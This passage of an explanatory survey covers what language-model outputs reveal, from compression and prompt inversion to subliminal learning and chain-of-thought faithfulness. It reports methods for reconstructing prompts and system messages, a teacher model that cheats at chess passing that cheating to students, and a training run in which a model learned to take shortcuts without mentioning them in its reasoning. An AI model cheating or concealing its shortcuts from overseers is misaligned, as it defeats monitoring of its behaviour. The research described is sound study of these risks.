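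These ratios are not directly comparable with the 2023 ratios. Delétang and colleagues divide the compressed size by the size of the text in bytes, while Rinberg and colleagues divide it by the size of a plain list of token numbers, which takes about 15 bits per token for Mistral. An English token is typically about four characters, or 32 bits of ordinary text, so the same compressed file would have a ratio roughly half as large on the 2023 measure.

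If the exact wording doesn't matter, the sender can shorten the text before compressing it. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 solve competition problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible, keeping enough to infer the answer. A single rewrite of each solution cut the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, and choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites cut it to 0.034. The rewrites were about four times shorter, but the compressed size only halved, because the rewrites removed predictable phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which took few bits to encode, and kept equations, which were harder to predict.

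It is less clear how much of the explanation the rewrites preserve. To check them, the researchers masked the final answer in the original solution and tested whether the model could recover it from its own short rewrite. They acknowledge that a rewrite might reveal the answer through a clue, such as that it is a two-digit prime, without preserving the reasoning.

### Ten yes-or-no questions

In the paper's most extreme method, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tries a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The sender can run an identical copy of Haiku to get the same questions, so it only has to send the ten answers.

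For GSM8K, the school mathematics test, Opus's solutions average 195 tokens. The researchers count each token as a choice among 100,277 equally likely ones, or 16.6 bits. The compression ratio is therefore

10 / (195 × 16.6) ≈ 0.003

For the longer solutions to AIME problems, it is 0.0006. The paper describes this as more than 100 times better than earlier compression with language models.

Part of the difference comes from the denominator, which counts Opus's solution at 16.6 bits per token, a rate nobody would use to send it. At the ratio of 0.09 that the adapted models achieved on conversations, the solution would take about 290 bits, and ten bits is about a thirtieth of that. Also, the receiver gets a new attempt by Haiku, which is often still wrong, instead of Opus's solution.

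The ten-bit figure also requires both copies of Haiku to behave identically. If they don't, the two sides have to exchange the questions as well. When the researchers compressed 90 transcripts with a method that tolerates small differences between machines, they averaged about 720 bits each. The extra bits matter less if only outgoing data is limited, as in the security use the researchers propose. Letting very little data out of a data centre makes it hard for a thief to copy a model's weights, but Haiku's questions could still come in on a separate channel with no limit.

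### What the ten bits contribute

Haiku gets a second attempt at each problem and a structured way to check its work, which might help it regardless of which model answers its questions. To measure this, Rinberg and colleagues also had Haiku answer its own questions. The table shows the percentage of problems that Haiku solved after ten questions, averaged over three trials, among those that it first got wrong and a larger model got right.

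| Test | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
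| MBPP, short programs | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

The paper's abstract reports that ten questions recover 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Those figures are for Opus answering the questions, and the 72 per cent comes from just 12 problems. On GSM8K, Haiku recovers 19.1 per cent of the gap by answering the questions itself, without any outside information, and Opus's answers add 4.2 points, or about five problems. On AIME, Haiku does slightly better with its own answers. Over all 557 problems, Haiku solves about 107 with its own answers and 118 with Opus's, so the ten bits from Opus account for about 11 problems, or 2 per cent of the total.

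Even that may be too generous, because the model answering the questions may have seen the correct solution. The main text states that it could, while an appendix states that in the main results it relied on its own solution. A variant of the protocol that definitely withheld the correct solution recovered 22.0 per cent on average with Opus and 21.9 per cent with Haiku alone. This variant also let a judge end the questioning early, which may have contributed to the smaller gap.

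The transcripts also suggest that Opus's answers often matter little. In 31 per cent of the recoveries, Opus answered "yes" to all ten questions. If Haiku expects a "yes" 80 per cent of the time, ten in a row carry 3.2 bits. In one published example, milk and eggs cost $5 and the taxed items $11, and Haiku asks whether the total of $16 is correct. Opus wrongly says no, and Haiku still ends up with the right answer. The answers were more helpful in another 37 per cent of recoveries, where most were "yes" but one or two corrected a misunderstanding, such as what "10 times more than the fourth friend" means.

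Ten bits are enough to identify any AIME answer. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten questions can find it by halving the remaining range each time, starting with whether the answer is above 499. On problems that Opus can solve, this would recover 100 per cent instead of 6.9. Rinberg and colleagues make a similar point about GPQA, where two bits are enough to choose among four options. Halving the range would also find the first five decimal places of √17 in 17 questions, although they claim that no series of yes-or-no questions could help a model that can't work those digits out. Haiku instead asks whether its steps are right. It may check every step of an approach that was wrong from the start, or ask whether a program with a bug should have type hints.

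The experiment therefore measures how good Haiku's questions are more than how few bits an answer needs. Using 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small and inconsistent gains. Having Opus write the questions helped more on programs and expert questions. But the receiver can't regenerate those questions without Opus, so the sender would have to transmit them too, and a well-chosen question can itself be a hint.

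For the same reason, the results give little evidence for or against the three accounts of how models work. With a few bits of help, Haiku's success varies between kinds of problem, as the partial-pattern view predicts, but it varies almost as much with no help.

### Whether computation can add information

When Haiku answers its own questions, it gets no new information and still corrects some of its mistakes. This seems to conflict with a basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the evidence about it and Y anything computed from X without another look at W. Then

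I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

For example, software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a cat can't add evidence about where the cat was. Similarly, the result of applying a fixed calculation f to X can't have more entropy than X (H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)).

Finzi and colleagues compare these rules with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules of chess and a short training program, and ended with superhuman skill and megabytes of learned weights. Shannon's theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing, because someone with unlimited computing power could have worked out the same strategies from the rules. Real readers have limited computing power, so being able to deduce something in principle is different from having it. This is also why processing can increase usable information.

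Their definition starts with all the programs P that can predict some data X within a time limit T. It picks the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. For the chosen program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure such an observer can learn, and the second is the data's time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random to that observer.

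Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can both grow through computation. If a strong pseudorandom generator expands a 256-bit key into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is still at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits. The proof assumes that secure generators exist. The output's epiplexity stays close to zero.

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can also create structure. Each one is a row of cells that are either on or off, with a rule that updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 updates. The models quickly learned to predict the result under rule 15 but made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. The three rules are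 equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but the models had much to learn only from rule 54.

The order of the data also matters. If a chess record gives the moves first, a model can follow them to work out the final position, but if the final position comes first, the model has to infer how the game got there. Both orders contain the same Shannon information, but with enough training, putting the final position first produced higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity.

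Epiplexity is hard to measure precisely, and the paper's two methods typically give estimates that differ several-fold. It also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. A text with high epiplexity isn't necessarily true or useful.

The inequality still limits what a model can report about the world. If neither the prompt nor the weights contain evidence about where the cat is, the model can't find out by reasoning. But the answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a model can reach it by computation alone, and a reader who couldn't have done the computation learns something from the result.

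### New information per turn

In a long conversation, a model may keep writing after it has nothing new to add. *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Gorle, Yadav and Weissman, 2025) proposes two measures of this. Information gain per turn is the number of new bits a reply contributes; the token waste ratio is the share of the reply that is redundant given the conversation so far. For example, if a reply would take 300 bits to encode on its own but only 120 given the earlier turns, it would add 120 bits and be 60 per cent redundant.

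Gorle and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The gain per turn fell when the user supplied nothing new, and redundancy rose when sampling was deterministic. Replies to questions unrelated to the earlier conversation added as much as they would have without it. They also derived an upper limit on what one turn can convey, and report that the models stayed well below it because they repeated themselves and forgot earlier material.

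These models are now old, and newer ones may repeat themselves less. Like other bit counts, the measures also don't capture usefulness, since a string of random characters would add many new bits and a useful reply may add few. For example, if a model checks a calculation and confirms the result, its reply is largely predictable, but the user has more reason to trust the answer.

### Two lengths for one proof

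A mathematical proof is an extreme case, because it follows entirely from its axioms. In principle, a short program could list every possible proof in order of length, check each one and stop at the first that proves the theorem. A reader with unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing from seeing the proof. Everyone else can search for more than a century without finding one, as mathematicians have for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

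On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. Two of the files state the results and derive them from theorems in the other files. The next day, Lean's users certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog.

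Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions. Not counting comments and blank lines, the short edition has about 76,000 lines, and the other, meant for human readers, has about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorem statements are identical to the originals and that the short edition passed every check.

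The first version was long mainly because its proofs were roundabout. An automatic search for code that the final theorems never use could remove only about 8 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). Volunteers later got the reduction to about a fifth, according to *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026). The rewrite then made the proof far shorter, but two days later, after more than 2,000 further edits, the readable edition was about 480,000 lines in total. Dehaye thinks shortening it much more will take a new mathematical idea.

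The two versions may differ less in entropy than in line count. If many of the 17 million lines in the first version resemble one another, a good compressor would shrink it much more than the second. The short edition does show that a computer needs no more than 76,000 lines to confirm the theorems.

The amount a reader learns is a separate quantity, which depends on what the reader already believed. A mathematician who was already 99 per cent sure that the hypothesis was true gained only 0.014 bits from learning that it was. Anyone who trusted the checks of the first version gained no more bits on that question from the second. But Jay reports that compiling the first version took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, while an ordinary computer can build the second, shorter version in an hour or two, so many more people can now check the proof.

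The longer of the two new editions is better for understanding the argument, because it has a clearer structure and extensive explanations. A number theorist can get the outline from a much shorter text. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains it in three steps: a bound on certain sums over primes, an analysis showing that the bound rules out zeros on one side of a line, and a symmetry that puts the remaining zeros on the line itself. That summary is useful only to people who already know the methods it names, and it leaves out the difficult part, proving the bound. Rubinstein has been writing a fuller guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of several AI models. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

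## What a text reveals about its prompt and the model that wrote it

Someone who finds "The capital of Australia is Canberra" in a chat log without the prompt can easily guess what the user wanted to know. The exact wording is harder, because "What's the capital of Australia?" and "Tell me Australia's capital" would get the same reply. If eight wordings are equally likely, the reader is missing 3 bits about the prompt that the reply can't provide. On average, an output reveals as many bits about its prompt as the prompt does about the output, because mutual information is symmetric.

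Researchers measure how much information about a prompt remains by trying to reconstruct the prompt. Their success depends heavily on whether they can see the model's internal states, its next-token probabilities or only the text it wrote.

### Distinct inputs and distinct internal states

Several steps inside a transformer lose information. One of them rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, for example, so the original size is gone. It was therefore natural to assume that two different prompts could leave a model in the same state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Let r(s; θ) be the final activations at the last token of a prompt s, in a model with weights θ. For two different prompts s and s′, the squared distance between the states is

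h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The operations in a standard transformer are so smooth that h is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set of settings with zero volume, just as a curve has zero area. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing a setting in which the two prompts give different states. Weights picked at random at the start of training therefore have zero probability of being in the zero-volume set, and the researchers show that training doesn't move them into it.

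They also looked for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two prompts that gave the same last-token state in any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every possible next token to each. In Gemma 3 1B this produced about 343 billion pairs, and again none matched.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers can't store. At 16 bits per number, the last-token state of Llama 3.1 8B has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. There are more possible 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a state, even if nobody ever finds such a pair.

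Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all of their 20-token test prompts to GPT-2 Small exactly, using the model's weights and its hidden states at every position. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so they could identify the tokens one at a time. The last state alone should also determine the whole prompt, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work.

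The theorem does not imply that a prompt can be recovered from the model's output. Suppose one wording of the question about Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.981 and another gives it 0.978. The internal states differ, as the theorem requires, but the model will almost always write "Canberra" in both cases. The theorem does not guarantee a large difference, and a small difference usually disappears when the model picks a single token.

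### From probabilities to words

The next-token probabilities keep nearly all the information in the last state. A model computes its scores by multiplying that state by a fixed table, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that this step can be undone, up to a fixed linear transformation. About 4,096 log-probabilities are enough to do this for a state of 4,096 numbers. Nazir and colleagues trained a separate model, an inverter, to reconstruct prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat from these probabilities without access to Llama's weights.

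The inverter recovered 24 per cent of new prompts exactly from the probabilities for a single output token. An inverter trained on longer outputs recovered 51 per cent from 64 output tokens, compared with 23 per cent for the best earlier method. On requests for computer code, which came from a different collection than the training prompts, the rate rose from 17 to 60 per cent.

The longer outputs should add no information in Shannon's sense, because the first set of probabilities should already identify the prompt, and with greedy decoding the prompt determines everything the model writes. The later probabilities still add usable information, because they make the same facts easier to extract. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" only after the model wrote "fear", several steps in.

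System messages, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, were much harder to recover. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared words, the reconstructions scored 0.34 and 0.38 on two collections of system messages, compared with 0.89 for ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning makes models less likely to reveal them. The inverter also did badly on models it hadn't trained on. It scored 0.38 on Mistral 7B, while an older method that reads only the written output scored 0.61. Some of the information in the probabilities is therefore in a form specific to one model.

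*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of what probabilities and words reveal about an input, because it varied what was visible while keeping the method, model and inputs the same. Its program has the model's weights and searches for an input that would reproduce the observed output. The table shows the percentage of inputs, each one to three random tokens long, that the program recovered exactly from a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model.

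| Scores visible for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the text | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Top token only | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| Top 10 tokens | 34.7 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| Top 100 tokens | 91.8 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 tokens | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

Three random tokens carry about 47 bits, and a hundred output tokens can carry far more. But different inputs can lead to the same text, and the search identified only one input in six from the text alone. Some failures are also due to the search itself, because the success rate in the bottom row falls as the output gets longer, even though extra output can't remove information.

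With all the scores visible, Skapars and colleagues recovered 79.5 per cent of random inputs of up to ten tokens. The rate fell from 98.5 per cent at five tokens to 13.6 per cent at ten. Ordinary language was easier to recover, and with repeated attempts they recovered some natural sequences of up to 17 tokens, about the length of a sentence. This required both the model's weights and the scores.

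Results from written words alone are much weaker. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, tested an earlier method that reconstructs a prompt from one response by Llama 2 7B Chat. It recovered 4 per cent of user prompts exactly, averaged over eight collections. Given several responses, it recovered no system prompts exactly, though its reconstructions had an average vector similarity of 0.91 to the originals. The method seems to recover general meaning much better than wording. In the same tests, a method that uses next-token probabilities recovered only 0.05 per cent of user prompts, so these rates depend on the method's quality and training as well as the information available.

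A method from July 2026 appears to do far better using a single response, without access to weights or scores. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) generated text with the target model, reversed the order of the tokens and trained a new model to continue the reversed text. When given a reversed response, it goes on to generate the prompt in reverse. For Qwen3 0.6B Chat, they report an "exact match" of 64.8 per cent on 100 test prompts.

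That figure probably doesn't mean that the method recovered 65 whole prompts. The paper also reports an average token overlap of 63.6 per cent, and this average can't be lower than the share of prompts recovered perfectly, since each of those has an overlap of 100 per cent. The earlier text-only method scored 25.4 per cent on the same measure, so the new method may well be an improvement, but its result isn't comparable with the 51 per cent from probabilities. On responses from Llama 2, the score fell to 17 per cent. Suhail and colleagues also aren't always trying to recover the original prompt. Many prompts lead to similar responses, and someone trying to prevent a harmful response would want to find as many of those prompts as possible.

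### Subliminal learning

A model's outputs also carry traces of the model itself, some of which no human reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy never saw the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

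The lists can carry far more information than such a signal needs. A list of ten numbers below 1,000 can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 lists can carry about a million bits. Picking one animal out of 16 takes only 4 bits.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why a shared origin helps. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and θ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small change. On any input, the change alters the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student has moved in the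 teacher's direction:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, can't move the student away from the teacher's weights. The argument fails if the student started from different weights, because the same change in output then requires a different change in weights.

In the owl experiment, however, the teacher differed from the student only in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such a prompt acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. Training on the teacher's lists gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher but left the prompt in place, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Preferences for animals such as giraffes and frogs,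 whose vectors couldn't change the model's stated favourite, didn't transfer either. Vectors taken from OLMo also made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists, which fits the finding that preferences don't transfer between unrelated models.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later showed that a shared origin is not strictly necessary, using small base models that differ in known ways. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical size of the effect in those cases.

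| Teacher and student | Runs above every control, per cent | Median rise in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is usually weak, but it can be stronger when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when the teacher and student were identical models, partly because the probabilities include those of the animals' names.

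They also tested how much of the signal comes from how often the teacher uses each number. They replaced every number in the replies with a random one, drawn in proportion to how often the teacher began a list with it, which removed any pattern in the order. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Number frequencies alone can therefore carry much of the preference in some models but not in others.

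A model can even pick up a preference from numbers that no teacher chose. In the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers but skipped some of them when calculating the training error. By choosing which ones to skip, they changed the models' stated favourite animal. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between copies trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, so a number's effect depends on the model being trained.

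Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without a system prompt.

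Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion about LoRA. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of LoRA and found that the smallest worked best. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest set of added weights named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. But penalties that kept the weights small also strengthened the effect in larger sets of added weights, as did more data. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the lists than many separate adjustments. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when all the weights were trained.

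The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and for none with male names. Another teacher cheated at chess, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model. In both experiments the students were trained on the teacher's highest probabilities as well as its numbers.

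The hardest skill tested was predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, while students that learned from the teacher's words alone explained none. Traits can also transfer inexactly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) report that students sometimes acquired a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical.

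### What written reasoning says about the computation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it to learn how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers test whether the model uses this text by altering it and letting the model continue. If they insert a mistake and the answer changes accordingly, the model was relying on the text. The model didn't need the words if it does equally well when researchers replace them with a row of dots.

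Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on an Anthropic model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. With dots in place of its written reasoning, the model did no better than when it answered immediately, so the benefit of reasoning came from the words and not merely from extra processing time. Mistakes inserted into the reasoning often changed the model's answers to algebra problems but seldom changed its answers to school science questions, which it could apparently have answered without written reasoning.

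However, models can learn to reach answers with the help of text that doesn't explain how they did so. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to find three numbers in a list that added up to a given total. With dots before the answer, the models solved problems that they couldn't solve when answering immediately, although they needed special training to use the dots. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes transformers trained to solve mazes with reasoning steps that belonged to other mazes. These models did about as well as transformers trained with the correct steps.

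A model's written reasoning may leave out important steps even when the model uses it. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding two numbers, but it had added them another way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do a sum while copying a sentence about a painting. A test that changes only the written steps can't detect unwritten ones.

Training can also make reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty seems to have partly taught the model to keep quiet about shortcuts, so its reasoning would have misled anyone who used it to judge the model's behaviour.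 Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

How much a text reveals about its source has little to do with how much it reveals about the world. The numbers written by the teacher model that prefers owls tell a person nothing about the world, but a copy of the teacher trained on them can acquire the same preference. The sentence about Canberra states a fact about Australia, but almost any model could have written it in reply to any of several questions, so it is poor evidence of which model wrote it.
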